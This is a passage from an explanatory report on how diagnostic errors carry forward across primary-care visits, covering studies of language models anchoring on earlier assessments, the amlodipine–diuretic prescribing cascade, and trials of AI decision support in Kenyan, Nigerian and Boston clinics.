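When *p* is 0.05 and *r* is 0.5, patients have a wrong diagnosis at 9% of visits. If *r* is 0.1 instead, the share is 33%. A wrong diagnosis lasts 1/*r* visits on average, which is two visits in the first case and ten in the second.

The table shows what happens to a patient who starts with a correct diagnosis. The chance of a new error is 5% per visit in every row.

| Chance that a visit corrects a wrong diagnosis | Wrong visits in the first 10 | Wrong visits in the first 20 | Long-run share |
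|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (same as independent errors) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.8 | 1.7 | 9% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 4.9 | 33% |
| Never | 2.4 | 7.8 | 100% |

The long-run share depends only on the ratio of *p* to *r*. If *r* is 0.1, either halving the rate of new errors (*p*) or doubling the rate of correction (*r*) reduces the share from 33% to 20%. A test on single visits can give some idea of *p* but not of *r*.

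Real correction rates also change over time. An underactive thyroid becomes easier to recognise as it gets worse, which raises *r*. Clinicians may be less likely to question a diagnosis that several colleagues have repeated in their notes, which would lower *r*.

### Programs that copy experts

The bottom row of the table matches a result from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's decisions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a program that makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. Such a program can make as many as *T*²ε mistakes over *T* steps of its own decisions.

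*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an intuitive explanation of how errors accumulate. The chance that the first error comes at step *t* is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If the program gets every step wrong from then on, it makes *T* − *t* + 1 errors. Multiplying each error count by its probability and adding the results for ε = 0.05 gives the 2.4 and 7.8 in the table. Doubling the number of steps more than triples the expected errors, and nearly quadruples them when ε is very small.

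After a bad decision, the program is more likely to make another, because an expert's records contain few examples of what to do next. Records from careful GPs would include many patients whose ankles swelled on amlodipine and who then took a lower dose, but far fewer who had already spent three months on an unnecessary water tablet. A program trained on these records could be 95% accurate in the first situation and much less accurate in the second.

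*T*²ε is a worst case, and mistakes can grow more slowly. In DAgger, a method proposed by Ross and colleagues, the program makes its own decisions, the expert marks what they would have done in each resulting situation, and the program trains on these examples too. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to *T*, as long as the expert could recover from a bad decision within a few steps. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. Developers could not let a program make mistakes on real patients for this purpose, but they could use simulated patients.

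Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a program that learns only from fixed records can sometimes avoid the quadratic growth. The expert must always make the same choice in the same situation. The program must be able to represent the expert's rule, use the same rule at every step, and be trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it heavily for giving a low probability to what the expert did. If the expert's choices vary, quadratic growth can remain in the worst case.

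GPs vary in their decisions, as the London practices with different preferences for a second diabetes drug showed. Even a consistent GP looks inconsistent in the data if the reasons for a choice aren't recorded. Unrecorded reasons also cause confounding. The more favourable results may therefore not apply to a program that learns to copy GPs' decisions from clinical records.

Language models learn partly by imitation, since they first train to predict text that people wrote. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a related effect in long tasks outside medicine. Models became less accurate late in a task even when the researchers gave them an error-free history, so the length of the text was part of the problem. Their accuracy fell further when the history contained their own mistakes, and this was also true of larger models.

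### Questions that nobody asks

A carried-over error can start with missing information. If the online form in week 6 does not ask Ruth whether she has started any new tablets, staff will see a request about swollen ankles from a 62-year-old woman with diabetes. Her drug list will include amlodipine, but nothing will connect it to the swelling.

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 32 language models request the clinical information they need. A blood cancer specialist wrote 20 difficult cases for the test, which lowers the risk that the models had been trained on them. Each case had three rounds: the first outpatient visit, the first week in hospital and the planning of long-term treatment. In each round, the model could request one piece of information per turn, such as a scan or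 a biopsy result, and then had to give a diagnosis, a list of alternative diagnoses and a treatment plan.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68% overall, and the average was 56%. Models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, when the genetic results that guide treatment became available. They made an average of 7.5 requests in the first round and 1.8 in the last.

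Models that obtained more of the information scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. More capable models may be better at both requesting information and diagnosing, so this does not prove that extra requests improved the diagnoses. The finding is also a poor guide to general practice because all 20 patients had a serious blood disease.

Braitsch and colleagues also followed each diagnosis from the first round to the last. Of the 323 that were wrong or only partly right at first, 34% were fully correct by the third round, while 51% of the 307 that were correct at first no longer were. These figures resemble *r* and *p*, but the second exaggerates how often models went wrong, because the third round required a more exact answer. A model that correctly named a type of leukaemia lost marks if it left out the genetic subtype. Completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17% to 12%. Models usually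 failed by keeping an early, general diagnosis when the evidence supported a more specific one.

These failures were hard to detect from the models' written reasoning. Another language model graded the reasoning of the 17 models that showed it in full, and 91% of the samples reached a threshold for high quality. A clinician can judge whether a clear explanation fits the facts the model had, but may not be able to tell from it which facts the model never requested.

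### Anchoring on an earlier judgement

Anchoring means giving an earlier judgement more weight than the current evidence supports. Doctors are prone to it, and a language-model system may behave similarly if its software passes the last assessment back to the model, as AMIE's software does by storing the patient state.

In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) measured this effect with US intensive care records. They chose 1,000 patients who later needed a ventilator and matched them by age, sex and type of unit with 1,000 who did not. At up to four points in the first day, a model estimated the chance that the patient would need a ventilator within the next 24 hours. After the first estimate, it made each one twice, once from the patient's data alone and once with its previous assessment added.

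Zeng and Zhang did most of their tests on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Adding the previous assessment made 46% of its 4,580 later estimates less accurate and 30% more accurate, and the average error rose by 3.6 percentage points. Qwen3-8B was the worst affected of the eight models they compared, and the smallest rise was 0.4 points. In every model, 53% to 60% of the estimates whose accuracy changed got worse. The result was similar when Qwen3-8B predicted the need for drugs that raise blood pressure.

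Some of this harm may come from a general upward shift in the estimates, a simpler cause than anchoring. Qwen3-8B's estimates were 9.5 points higher on average when it was given its previous assessment. No more than half of the estimates concerned a patient who went on a ventilator within 24 hours, so a general upward shift would worsen more estimates than it improved.

In a second experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's current data the same and changed only the previous estimate they gave Qwen3-8B, from 10% up to 90%, with no reasons attached. Raising it from 10% to 90% increased the new estimate by 26 points on average. In ordinary use, some movement could be sensible because an earlier assessment may reflect facts missing from the current data, but here the earlier estimate was invented. When it pointed towards the wrong outcome, the average error was 59 points, compared with 33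 when it pointed towards the right one.

Qwen3-8B also changed its estimate more in response to signs that the patient was getting worse than to signs of improvement. A strong worsening in the patient's breathing raised the estimate by 45 points, while an equally strong improvement lowered it by 26. Part of the gap arose because some estimates had more room to rise than to fall, but a difference remained after Zeng and Zhang adjusted for this. If a system in general practice had the same tendency, it would add a label such as "possible heart failure" more readily than it would remove one.

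These results have limits that matter for anyone choosing a system today. The eight models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and leading commercial models are generally thought to be much larger. Qwen3-8B was poor at the task, with an area under the curve of 0.545, where 0.5 is chance. Its earlier estimates contained little useful information, so a better model would have more reason to rely on its own earlier estimates. Intensive care staff take new measurements every few hours, whereas Ruth's practice may go weeks without any.

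### A rule for accepting a changed estimate

Zeng and Zhang tested two separate instructions on Qwen3-8B. One told the model to assess the current data first, and the other warned it that the previous assessment might be wrong or out of date. Each reduced the influence of the earlier estimate by just over one point, but neither reduced the average error, and the warning raised it slightly.

They then tested a rule that works outside the model, which they call Evidence-Validated Longitudinal Update. It has four steps:

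1. Obtain one estimate from the current data alone and another that also uses the previous assessment.
2. Compare seven measurements of breathing and blood gases with their previous values. Each counts +1 if it has clearly worsened, −1 if it has clearly improved and 0 otherwise.
3. Add these up to get a score.
4. Use the second estimate only if the score is large enough and points the same way as the difference between the estimates. Otherwise, use the first.

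Suppose the estimate is 30% from current data alone and 45% when the previous assessment is included. If the patient's oxygen level has dropped by three points and their breathing has become much faster, the score is +2, which meets the threshold of 2, so the rule uses 45%. If only the oxygen level had changed, the score would be +1 and the rule would use 30%.

At a threshold of 2, 47% of the accepted changes that affected accuracy made the estimate worse, compared with 60% without the rule. But the rule used the previous assessment for only 258 of the 4,580 estimates (5.6%). At a threshold of 3, 42% of such changes made the estimate worse, and the rule used the previous assessment for only 1.7% of estimates. On average, estimates with the changes accepted at a threshold of 2 were no more accurate than estimates based on the current data alone.

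For this task, then, developers could have left out the previous assessment and lost nothing. That would be riskier in general practice. A GP's note from week 7 might record that Ruth's lungs were clear and that she could lie flat without getting breathless, and perhaps nobody will check either again. It would make more sense to give the model the earlier findings but withhold the earlier conclusion until it has formed a new one. The voting rule would be hard to transfer, because Ruth might have only one new blood pressure reading and one kidney result over nine weeks.

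### Mistakes copied into the record

An uncertain judgement becomes harder to correct once it is recorded as fact. Suppose the GP in week 7 writes "swollen ankles, ?heart failure", and an AI summary drops the question mark. The pharmacist in week 9 then reads heart failure as a diagnosis. A referral letter and the specialist's reply may both repeat it, so that one guess appears in three documents that seem to confirm each other. A clinician reading the summary could notice the mistake, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output, makes this less likely.

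Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CLINICALMC*, tested how models perform when they work from their own earlier answers. Their benchmark has 7,079 hospital cases in Chinese or English, each covering several stages of treatment between admission and discharge. In one version of the test, the model started each task with the correct answers to all earlier tasks, while in the other it started with its own answers, including any mistakes. The first version resembles the situations the expert encounters in imitation learning, and the second resembles those the program creates for itself.

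On the English cases, three models scored 9 to 14 percentage points lower when they worked from their own answers. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, because Hou and colleagues marked every task after a model's first error in a case as invalid. On the Chinese cases, three models scored 1 to 4 points higher. Hou and colleagues suggest that these cases were shorter and simpler, so earlier answers could be useful clues. The test with the models' own answers also used a random sample of 100 cases instead of the full set, which could account for some of the change in either direction.

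Hou and colleagues also sorted 200 errors by hand into five types:

- unnecessary tests and treatments
- failure to notice small but important changes in the patient
- wrong diagnoses
- reasoning that did not fit the patient's condition
- other errors

Missing a small change matters especially in long-term care. If Ruth's kidney function fell a little each year, every result might still be within the normal range, and a system that looked only at the latest one would miss the decline. An unnecessary treatment can also cause later errors, because its side effects may look like a new illness.

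In cases with more stages, most models became worse at choosing tests and treatments as the case went on, but better at assessing the patient's condition. Hou and colleagues attribute the decline to long, repetitive histories, which made it harder for the models to respond to the current situation. The benchmark excludes patients who died, so it probably contains few of the errors with the worst consequences.

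### How a side effect becomes a new disease

Ruth's amlodipine is a calcium-channel blocker. These drugs can make ankles swell because they widen small arteries, which moves fluid from the blood into the surrounding tissue. The body as a whole does not have too much fluid, so diuretics (water tablets) typically don't relieve this swelling, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Diuretics can also harm patients with normal fluid levels, and The Hospitalist quotes researchers who warn of falls, incontinence and kidney injury.

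Vouri, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Magnitude of and Characteristics Associated With the Treatment*, looked for this prescribing cascade in the US insurance claims of 1.2 million people who had started a calcium-channel blocker and had no diagnosis of heart failure. They found that 19,210 people started a loop diuretic, a strong water tablet such as furosemide, in the year before starting the calcium-channel blocker, and 36,608 did so in the year after. The two numbers should have been similar if the drugs were unrelated.

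The difference is 17,398 people, or 1.4% of everyone who started a calcium-channel blocker. The estimate was 2.5% for those who started on a high dose and 1.0% for those who started on a low dose, as one would expect if the drug were the cause. Most of the extra prescriptions came in the first four months.

Some patients may have needed a diuretic later because their blood pressure was getting worse. Vouri and colleagues therefore ran the same comparison for ramipril and similar drugs, which do not cause ankle swelling. Patients started a loop diuretic 1.27 times as often after starting these drugs as before, compared with 1.87 times for calcium-channel blockers. If an increase of 1.27 times would occur without a cascade, the estimated share of patients with a true cascade falls from 1.4% to about 1%. Vouri and colleagues put the incidence of ankle swelling at 12%, so roughly one in ten patients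 with swelling would receive an unnecessary loop diuretic. Swelling is more common in older patients, affecting up to 30% according to *Reducing prescribing cascades*.

*Association of a calcium channel blocker and diuretic prescribing cascade* (Rochon, Austin and colleagues, 2023) studied 39,347 people in Ontario aged 66 or over who started a calcium-channel blocker. Within 90 days, 4.8% of them received a new diuretic. Over the next 90 days, their rate of emergency visits and hospital admissions was 21% higher than that of matched patients without a diuretic (95% confidence interval 2% to 43%), so the true increase could be very small. Some of those who received a diuretic may also have been sicker in ways that the matching did not capture.

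Clinicians can miss the cause even when both drugs are in the record. According to NHS SPS's *Evaluation of a Common Prescribing Cascade of Calcium Channel Blockers and Diuretics*, patients often don't report side effects, and clinicians often mistake reported side effects for a new disease, partly because they don't routinely ask about side effects. *Decision-Making and Downstream Outcomes of the Gabapentinoid-Diuretic Prescribing Cascade* (Growdon, Tjota and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of 120 older US veterans who may have had a similar cascade from gabapentin or pregabalin, drugs for nerve pain. Clinicians almost never documented considering the drug as a cause of the swelling.

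The table follows Ruth through a version of events in which every contact goes wrong.

| Contact | What goes wrong | What the next person or program finds | What could stop the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 0: GP starts amlodipine | Nobody mentions ankle swelling or takes blood | A new drug and a kidney result from 16 months ago | Tell Ruth about the side effect; take blood that day |
| Week 6: online request | The form does not ask about new drugs | "Swollen ankles, diabetes" | Ask what has changed in the past four months |
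| Week 7: a different GP | The GP suspects heart failure and prescribes furosemide | "?Heart failure", with a drug that seems to confirm it | Compare the date of the swelling with the date of the new drug; lower or stop amlodipine |
| Week 9: practice pharmacist | The question mark has gone; low potassium leads to a supplement | Heart failure and five drugs | Ask who made the diagnosis and on what evidence |
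| Month 4: Ruth feels dizzy and falls | A clinician treats the fall as a separate problem | A sixth drug or a hospital admission | Review all the drugs in the order in which she started them |

Vouri and colleagues write that the preferred response is to lower the dose or stop the drug, which usually reduces or clears the swelling. This also tests the diagnosis. If Ruth stops amlodipine and her ankles are no better after a few weeks, the GP has good reason to look again at her heart and kidneys. Breathlessness or swelling in only one leg would justify looking sooner. She will also need another treatment for her blood pressure.

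Several chances to stop a cascade help much less if they depend on the same note. Suppose the GP and three later reviewers each have a 50% chance of connecting the swelling with amlodipine. If they work independently, all four miss the connection in only 6% of cases. If the first GP's diagnosis of heart failure cuts the later reviewers' chances to 10% each, all four miss it in 36% of cases.

Software could help in week 6 or 7 by listing, beside each new symptom, every drug the patient started in the past four months and its common side effects. This requires only dates and a drug reference, not a language model. However, most new symptoms have nothing to do with a recent prescription, and clinicians soon learn to ignore a list that is usually irrelevant.

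### Tests and reviews that never happen

Clinicians can rarely correct a wrong diagnosis without new evidence, so a missed test or review can reduce *r* to zero until the patient's next contact. Suppose 1,000 patients on ramipril and metformin are due a kidney test, and 50 of them have a problem that calls for different treatment. If 90% of patients have the test and staff act on 95% of abnormal results, about 43 of the 50 get the right change in treatment. The other seven look much the same in the record as patients with healthy kidneys, because a missing result does not usually trigger an alert.

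A program can make this worse if it treats a recommended step as a completed one. The plan from week 0 might include "check kidney function". If the stored patient state does not separate planned steps from completed ones, the model in week 7 may proceed as if the test had been done and the result was normal. A safer design would store each planned test with a due date, the name of the person responsible and a status that changes only when a result arrives. Safety-netting also helps the patient catch a missing result. If Ruth knows that she should have a result within a week, she can call when none comes.

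None of the three benchmarks measures this kind of error. In *ClinicalMC*, the simulated patient always has the tests the doctor suggests. Braitsch and colleagues released any available result as soon as a model requested it. Zeng and Zhang used intensive care patients, whom nurses monitor around the clock.

### Newer models and ordinary practice

The strongest models tested so far recover from early errors more often than the average model. In the blood cancer cases, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its wrong or incomplete first diagnoses and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. Newer models also scored higher overall. But Opus 4.5's result is compatible with a true correction rate as low as 54%, because it rests on only six cases, and the cases in the test were unlike most of what a GP sees. The most recent models tested also included GPT-5.2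 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their makers have since released newer ones.

Size alone does not seem to explain the improvement. Zeng and Zhang found that the previous assessment did less harm in the larger Qwen and Mistral models than in the smaller ones, but slightly more in the larger version of MedGemma, a medical model from Google.

A more accurate model can correct a smaller share of its own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work on long tasks, describes a comparison in which the most accurate of three models corrected 17% of its errors without outside help, and the least accurate corrected 27%. The most accurate model's errors may have been harder to correct. The survey reports better results when a system can check its work against something external. In a clinic, that could be a new examination, a test result, or a colleague who sees the patient before reading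 the first diagnosis.

There is not yet direct evidence on how an early error in AI advice affects later decisions in primary care. The prescribing studies cover large numbers of people living at home but were not designed to study AI advice, and the patients in the language-model studies were in hospital or had complex cancers. An error in general practice could last longer because visits are weeks apart, or it could be easier to correct because the illness has had time to develop by the next visit.

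A practice could estimate *p* and *r* for ordinary care by reviewing patients whose diagnosis eventually became clear. For each contact, reviewers would mark whether the working diagnosis at the time was right. Repeating this with a system's stored assessments would show whether the system corrects errors faster than the clinicians do or keeps them in the record for longer.

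## What trials in working clinics found

In working clinics, AI advice has improved some process measures, which track what clinicians do, such as ordering the right test or writing a sound plan. Nobody has yet shown that it leads to better patient outcomes, such as whether patients recover, are admitted to hospital or die.

Much of the evidence comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and handles most problems without a doctor. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic record. When an officer completes a field such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, and yellow marks advice that the officer can open or ignore.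 Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but they don't have to follow the advice.

### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without the tool at 15 of the clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each clinic from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, but its two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The main comparison starts on 1 March, after officers had a month to get used to the tool.

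The error rates below are approximations calculated from the paper's relative reductions in errors and its figures for how many visits it takes to avoid one error.

| What the physicians rated | Errors without AI | Errors with AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

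The physicians judged strictly, finding a treatment error in about half of all visits even with the tool. Yet only about 4% of the patients who answered a follow-up call eight days later said they weren't feeling better. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would by chance. Such disagreement makes the comparison less precise but shouldn't favour either group.

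A bigger problem is that the physicians saw only the notes. Suppose an officer always asks patients like Ruth about breathlessness, but writes down the answer only after a yellow alert. The alert would improve the rating without changing the care. Ratings improved most for history-taking, where this could easily happen. Better notes can't so easily explain why officers with the tool also prescribed fewer wrong drugs.

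This result depended on coaching as well as the software. At first, about 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the officer had AI Consult. (The software ran silently for officers without it, so Penda could count their alerts too.) Penda then coached the officers, appointed champions at each clinic and told each officer how they ranked. The share fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. A clinic that installed AI Consult without the coaching might therefore see little benefit.

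In the follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no recorded answer. OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the physicians who rated the notes.

### The trial that counted treatment failures

A randomised trial funded by the Gates Foundation began at Penda four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial enrolled 9,691 patients, who saw 103 clinical officers. The researchers randomised officers rather than patients, assigning 52 to AI Consult and 51 to the usual record, because an officer who switched between the two might carry over what they had learned from the tool. Some officers in the control group may have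 learned from it in the earlier study, which would narrow any difference between the groups.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or a death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians who didn't know which group the officer was in decided which events counted.

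Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were about 8% higher with AI, but 23% lower after adjustment for the clinic and the officer (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjusted result is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or slight harm.

Readers of the news could easily get opposite impressions. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw percentages, in which AI looks slightly worse. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* gives the adjusted figure, a 23% decrease in failures. Both say the difference was not statistically significant.

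The reversal most likely happened because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, 1,088 of the 1,489 patients saw an officer with AI, compared with 90 of 675 at Pipeline. If some clinics have sicker patients, or patients who come back more readily, the group with more patients at those clinics will have more failures regardless of what the software does. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

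| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic X | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
| Clinic Y | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

AI reduces failures by a fifth at each clinic, but appears to increase them overall because most of the AI patients attend the clinic where failures are more common. Differences between officers can have a similar effect. If two or three officers in the AI group had many failures, they would raise the group's raw failure rate, but the adjusted analysis would attribute part of the excess to those officers.

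For this reason, the adjusted figure is the better estimate, and the researchers had based their main analysis on it. The estimated effect favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them.

### Why better plans may not show within a fortnight

In the 2,000 trial visits that the family physicians reviewed, officers with AI had about 1.7 times the odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and patients were equally satisfied.

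Such improvements can leave 14-day outcomes almost unchanged because most of these patients were going to recover anyway. About 60% had a fever or an infection, and many infections clear up even without the best treatment. In the earlier study, AI Consult prevented roughly 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 20 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure within two weeks, the tool would prevent three or four failures per 1,000 patients. The trial's estimate was five fewer failures, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, so the two studies are compatible.

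The trial was too small to detect an effect of that size. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which is a very large effect for software that comments on notes. Detecting a 23% reduction would take about 40,000 patients, based on the usual formula and the trial's own allowance for patients who share an officer. Hospital admissions and deaths are even rarer, and the researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference in them would take more than 100,000 people.

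Two weeks is also too short for some benefits to appear. A clinician who starts Ruth on the right blood pressure tablet may prevent a stroke eight years later, but in the first two weeks she is more likely to notice a side effect. The trial also provides little evidence about patients like her, since only 136 of the 9,347 people in the analysis were over 55. Penda audits its care regularly, which may leave less room for improvement than at other Kenyan clinics.

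The tool cost 4 US cents per patient to run, excluding software installation and staff coaching. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower in the AI group.

### From diabetes risk to treatment

Agweyu and colleagues also report several successive steps in the care of type 2 diabetes, which show where the sequence breaks down.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the analysis | 2,896 | 2,904 |
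| At risk of diabetes | 1,578 (54%) | 1,447 (50%) |
| At risk and tested | 92 (5.8% of those at risk) | 74 (5.1%) |
| Diagnosed with diabetes | 33 | 32 |
| Started treatment | 25 (76% of those diagnosed) | 24 (75%) |

About 19 in 20 patients at risk were not tested, with or without AI. The later steps went much better, with three-quarters of diagnosed patients starting treatment. If all of them had, eight more patients in the AI group would have been treated. If officers had instead tested half of the patients at risk, and one in ten of the extra tests had been positive, they would have found 65 more people with diabetes, twice as many as they diagnosed.

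More precise treatment advice would therefore do little for diabetes at these clinics. An officer can learn from AI Consult that a patient needs a glucose test, but somebody still has to order it, the patient has to agree and perhaps pay, and the result has to reach someone who will act on it. The advice disappears when the visit ends, so a tool that also tracked planned tests might achieve more with the same model, but nobody has tested that here. The figures also don't show why officers left patients untested. Half of the patients were classed as at risk, and some officers may reasonably have decided that the test could wait when a patient had a fever.

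The AI group had statistically significantly fewer patients classed as at risk. Agweyu and colleagues suggest this is because the model had already identified some patients as having diabetes. But almost the same number of patients in each group had a diabetes diagnosis, which gives that explanation little support unless the count excludes people whose diabetes was already known.

For high blood pressure, the problem came later in the sequence, when most diagnosed patients did not start treatment. Without AI, officers diagnosed 153 patients, and 36 of them started treatment. With AI, they diagnosed 132, and 23 started treatment. Chance could explain the differences between the groups.

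### One thousand red alerts

The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232.

The physicians then reviewed the officers' 1,000 decisions about whether to follow the advice and judged 716 of them unjustified. Officers ignored the advice in at most 232 of these cases, so they followed some or all of it in at least 484. For instance, an officer might add a missing temperature reading but keep the antibiotic that the alert had questioned. Counting such an alert as "accepted" would overstate the effect of the advice.

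Officers also kept some of the tool's harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when officers had to request the advice themselves. Physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 encounters, a risk in the officer's first notes was absent from the final notes. By that count, the tool removed fewer than two risks for each harmful recommendation that officers kept. The later version of the tool may well be safer, but the 42 unsafe alerts in the trial don't establish this, because red alerts are only one part of its output.

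Nobody attributed any of the trial's serious adverse events to AI Consult. Seventeen patients in the group without AI and 14 in the group with it died or were hospitalized. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### A second clinician in the same clinic

In Kenya, nobody re-examined the patients to check whether the officer's notes were right. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) added that check at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, for *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

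Each of 660 patients first saw a community health worker with a three-year diploma, who wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then saw the patient separately and provided the treatment, so the AI advice never affected anyone's care. Afterwards, the physician compared the health worker's two plans without being told which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, including those the physician had not planned to test.

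After seeing the model's advice, the health workers changed the prescription for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. They reported that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases, but the physicians saw almost no improvement. The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and errors were only about one percentage point less common in the revised plans, a difference that chance could explain. The share of plans with missing drugs fell from 38% to 36%, while tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

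The laboratory results were also mixed. For anaemia, the advice led to 27 more tests, one of which was positive. Offering the test to every adult with symptoms found anaemia in 11%, so the model was worse at choosing whom to test than that simple rule. For malaria, the revised plans dropped 30 tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that case, the model had rightly advised the health worker to make sure the test was positive before treating, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug, which made the plan worse.

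Three academic physicians then reviewed the written plans for 59 of the patients, chosen because the treating physician had seen serious harm in the first plan or a marked change in the second. The academics found errors in 63% of the original plans and 48% of the revised ones, while the treating physicians had found errors in 93% and 90%. Much of the disagreement concerned uncontrolled high blood pressure, which the model had prompted health workers to treat. The academics may have been right to give more weight to future strokes, but the treating physicians may have known that the patient had come about something else and was unlikely to take the tablets.

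In Kano, people who read the notes saw an improvement, but the people who had examined the patients mostly did not. This matters for the Kenyan results because both Kenyan studies measured the quality of decisions mainly from notes. However, the Nigerian health workers knew that somebody else would treat the patient, so they may have taken less care over which advice to accept.

Health workers were not good at choosing which of the model's suggestions to follow. The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient. GPT-5, another language model, classified 53% of these as bringing the health worker's plan closer to the physician's and 35% as moving it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, only slightly more than the 53% expected if they had picked at random. The physician's plan is not always the best one, but the physician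 had more training and had seen the patient.

Poor notes were only part of the problem. Abaluck and colleagues reran the model with the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's. The model's suggestions about tests improved, but it still proposed more than one change per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's.

### AMIE with real patients

AMIE, the Google system that outscored physicians in simulated visits, has also been tested in a clinic for the first time. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment at a primary care practice in Boston. AMIE asked about each patient's problem and suggested possible diagnoses, and the clinician received a transcript and a summary. The study had no comparison group.

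A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and had to stop it if the patient was at risk of harming themselves or others, became very distressed, asked to stop, or might be clinically harmed by the conversation. None of the 100 chats had to be stopped. In three cases the physician spoke to the patient: to rule out an emergency, to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come, and to explain when to seek emergency care. Explaining this is called safety-netting, and it matters most when no physician is watching.

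Eight weeks later, the researchers determined each patient's final diagnosis from their records. AMIE's list had included that diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments and had ranked it first for 55. About half of the final diagnoses had no test to confirm them.

AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, which neither the patient nor the clinician saw. Physicians who didn't know the source rated these plans about as appropriate and safe as the clinicians' own, but less practical and less cost-effective. Unlike AMIE, the clinicians could examine the patient and read the full record. Many had also read AMIE's conversation first, so their plans may have drawn on its work. AMIE might do better on cost with access to the record, because it could then avoid repeating blood tests the patient had already had.

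The patients were also easier cases than a clinic sees on a typical day. The study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health problems, emergencies and anyone without a computer, and each patient was supposed to have a single complaint. Two people had to leave because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason on their booking, which is common in general practice.

### What no events in 100 cases can rule out

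A result of zero stops in 100 chats doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If a fraction *p* of all such chats would need stopping, the chance of seeing none in *n* chats is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.03.

Statisticians often approximate the upper limit as 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The Boston result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 chats in a row without a stop.

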